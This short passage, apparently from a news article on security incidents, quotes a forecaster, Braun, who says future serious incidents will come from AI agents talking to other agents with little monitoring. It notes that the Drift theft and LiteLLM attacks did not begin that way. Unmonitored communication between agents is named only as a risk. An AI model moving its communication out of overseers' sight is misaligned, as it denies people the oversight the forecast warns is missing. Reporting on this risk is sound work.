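Braun has since made another forecast, telling Pandagle that the next serious incidents would come from AI agents communicating with other agents, which hardly anyone monitors. Neither the Drift theft nor the LiteLLM attacks began that way.
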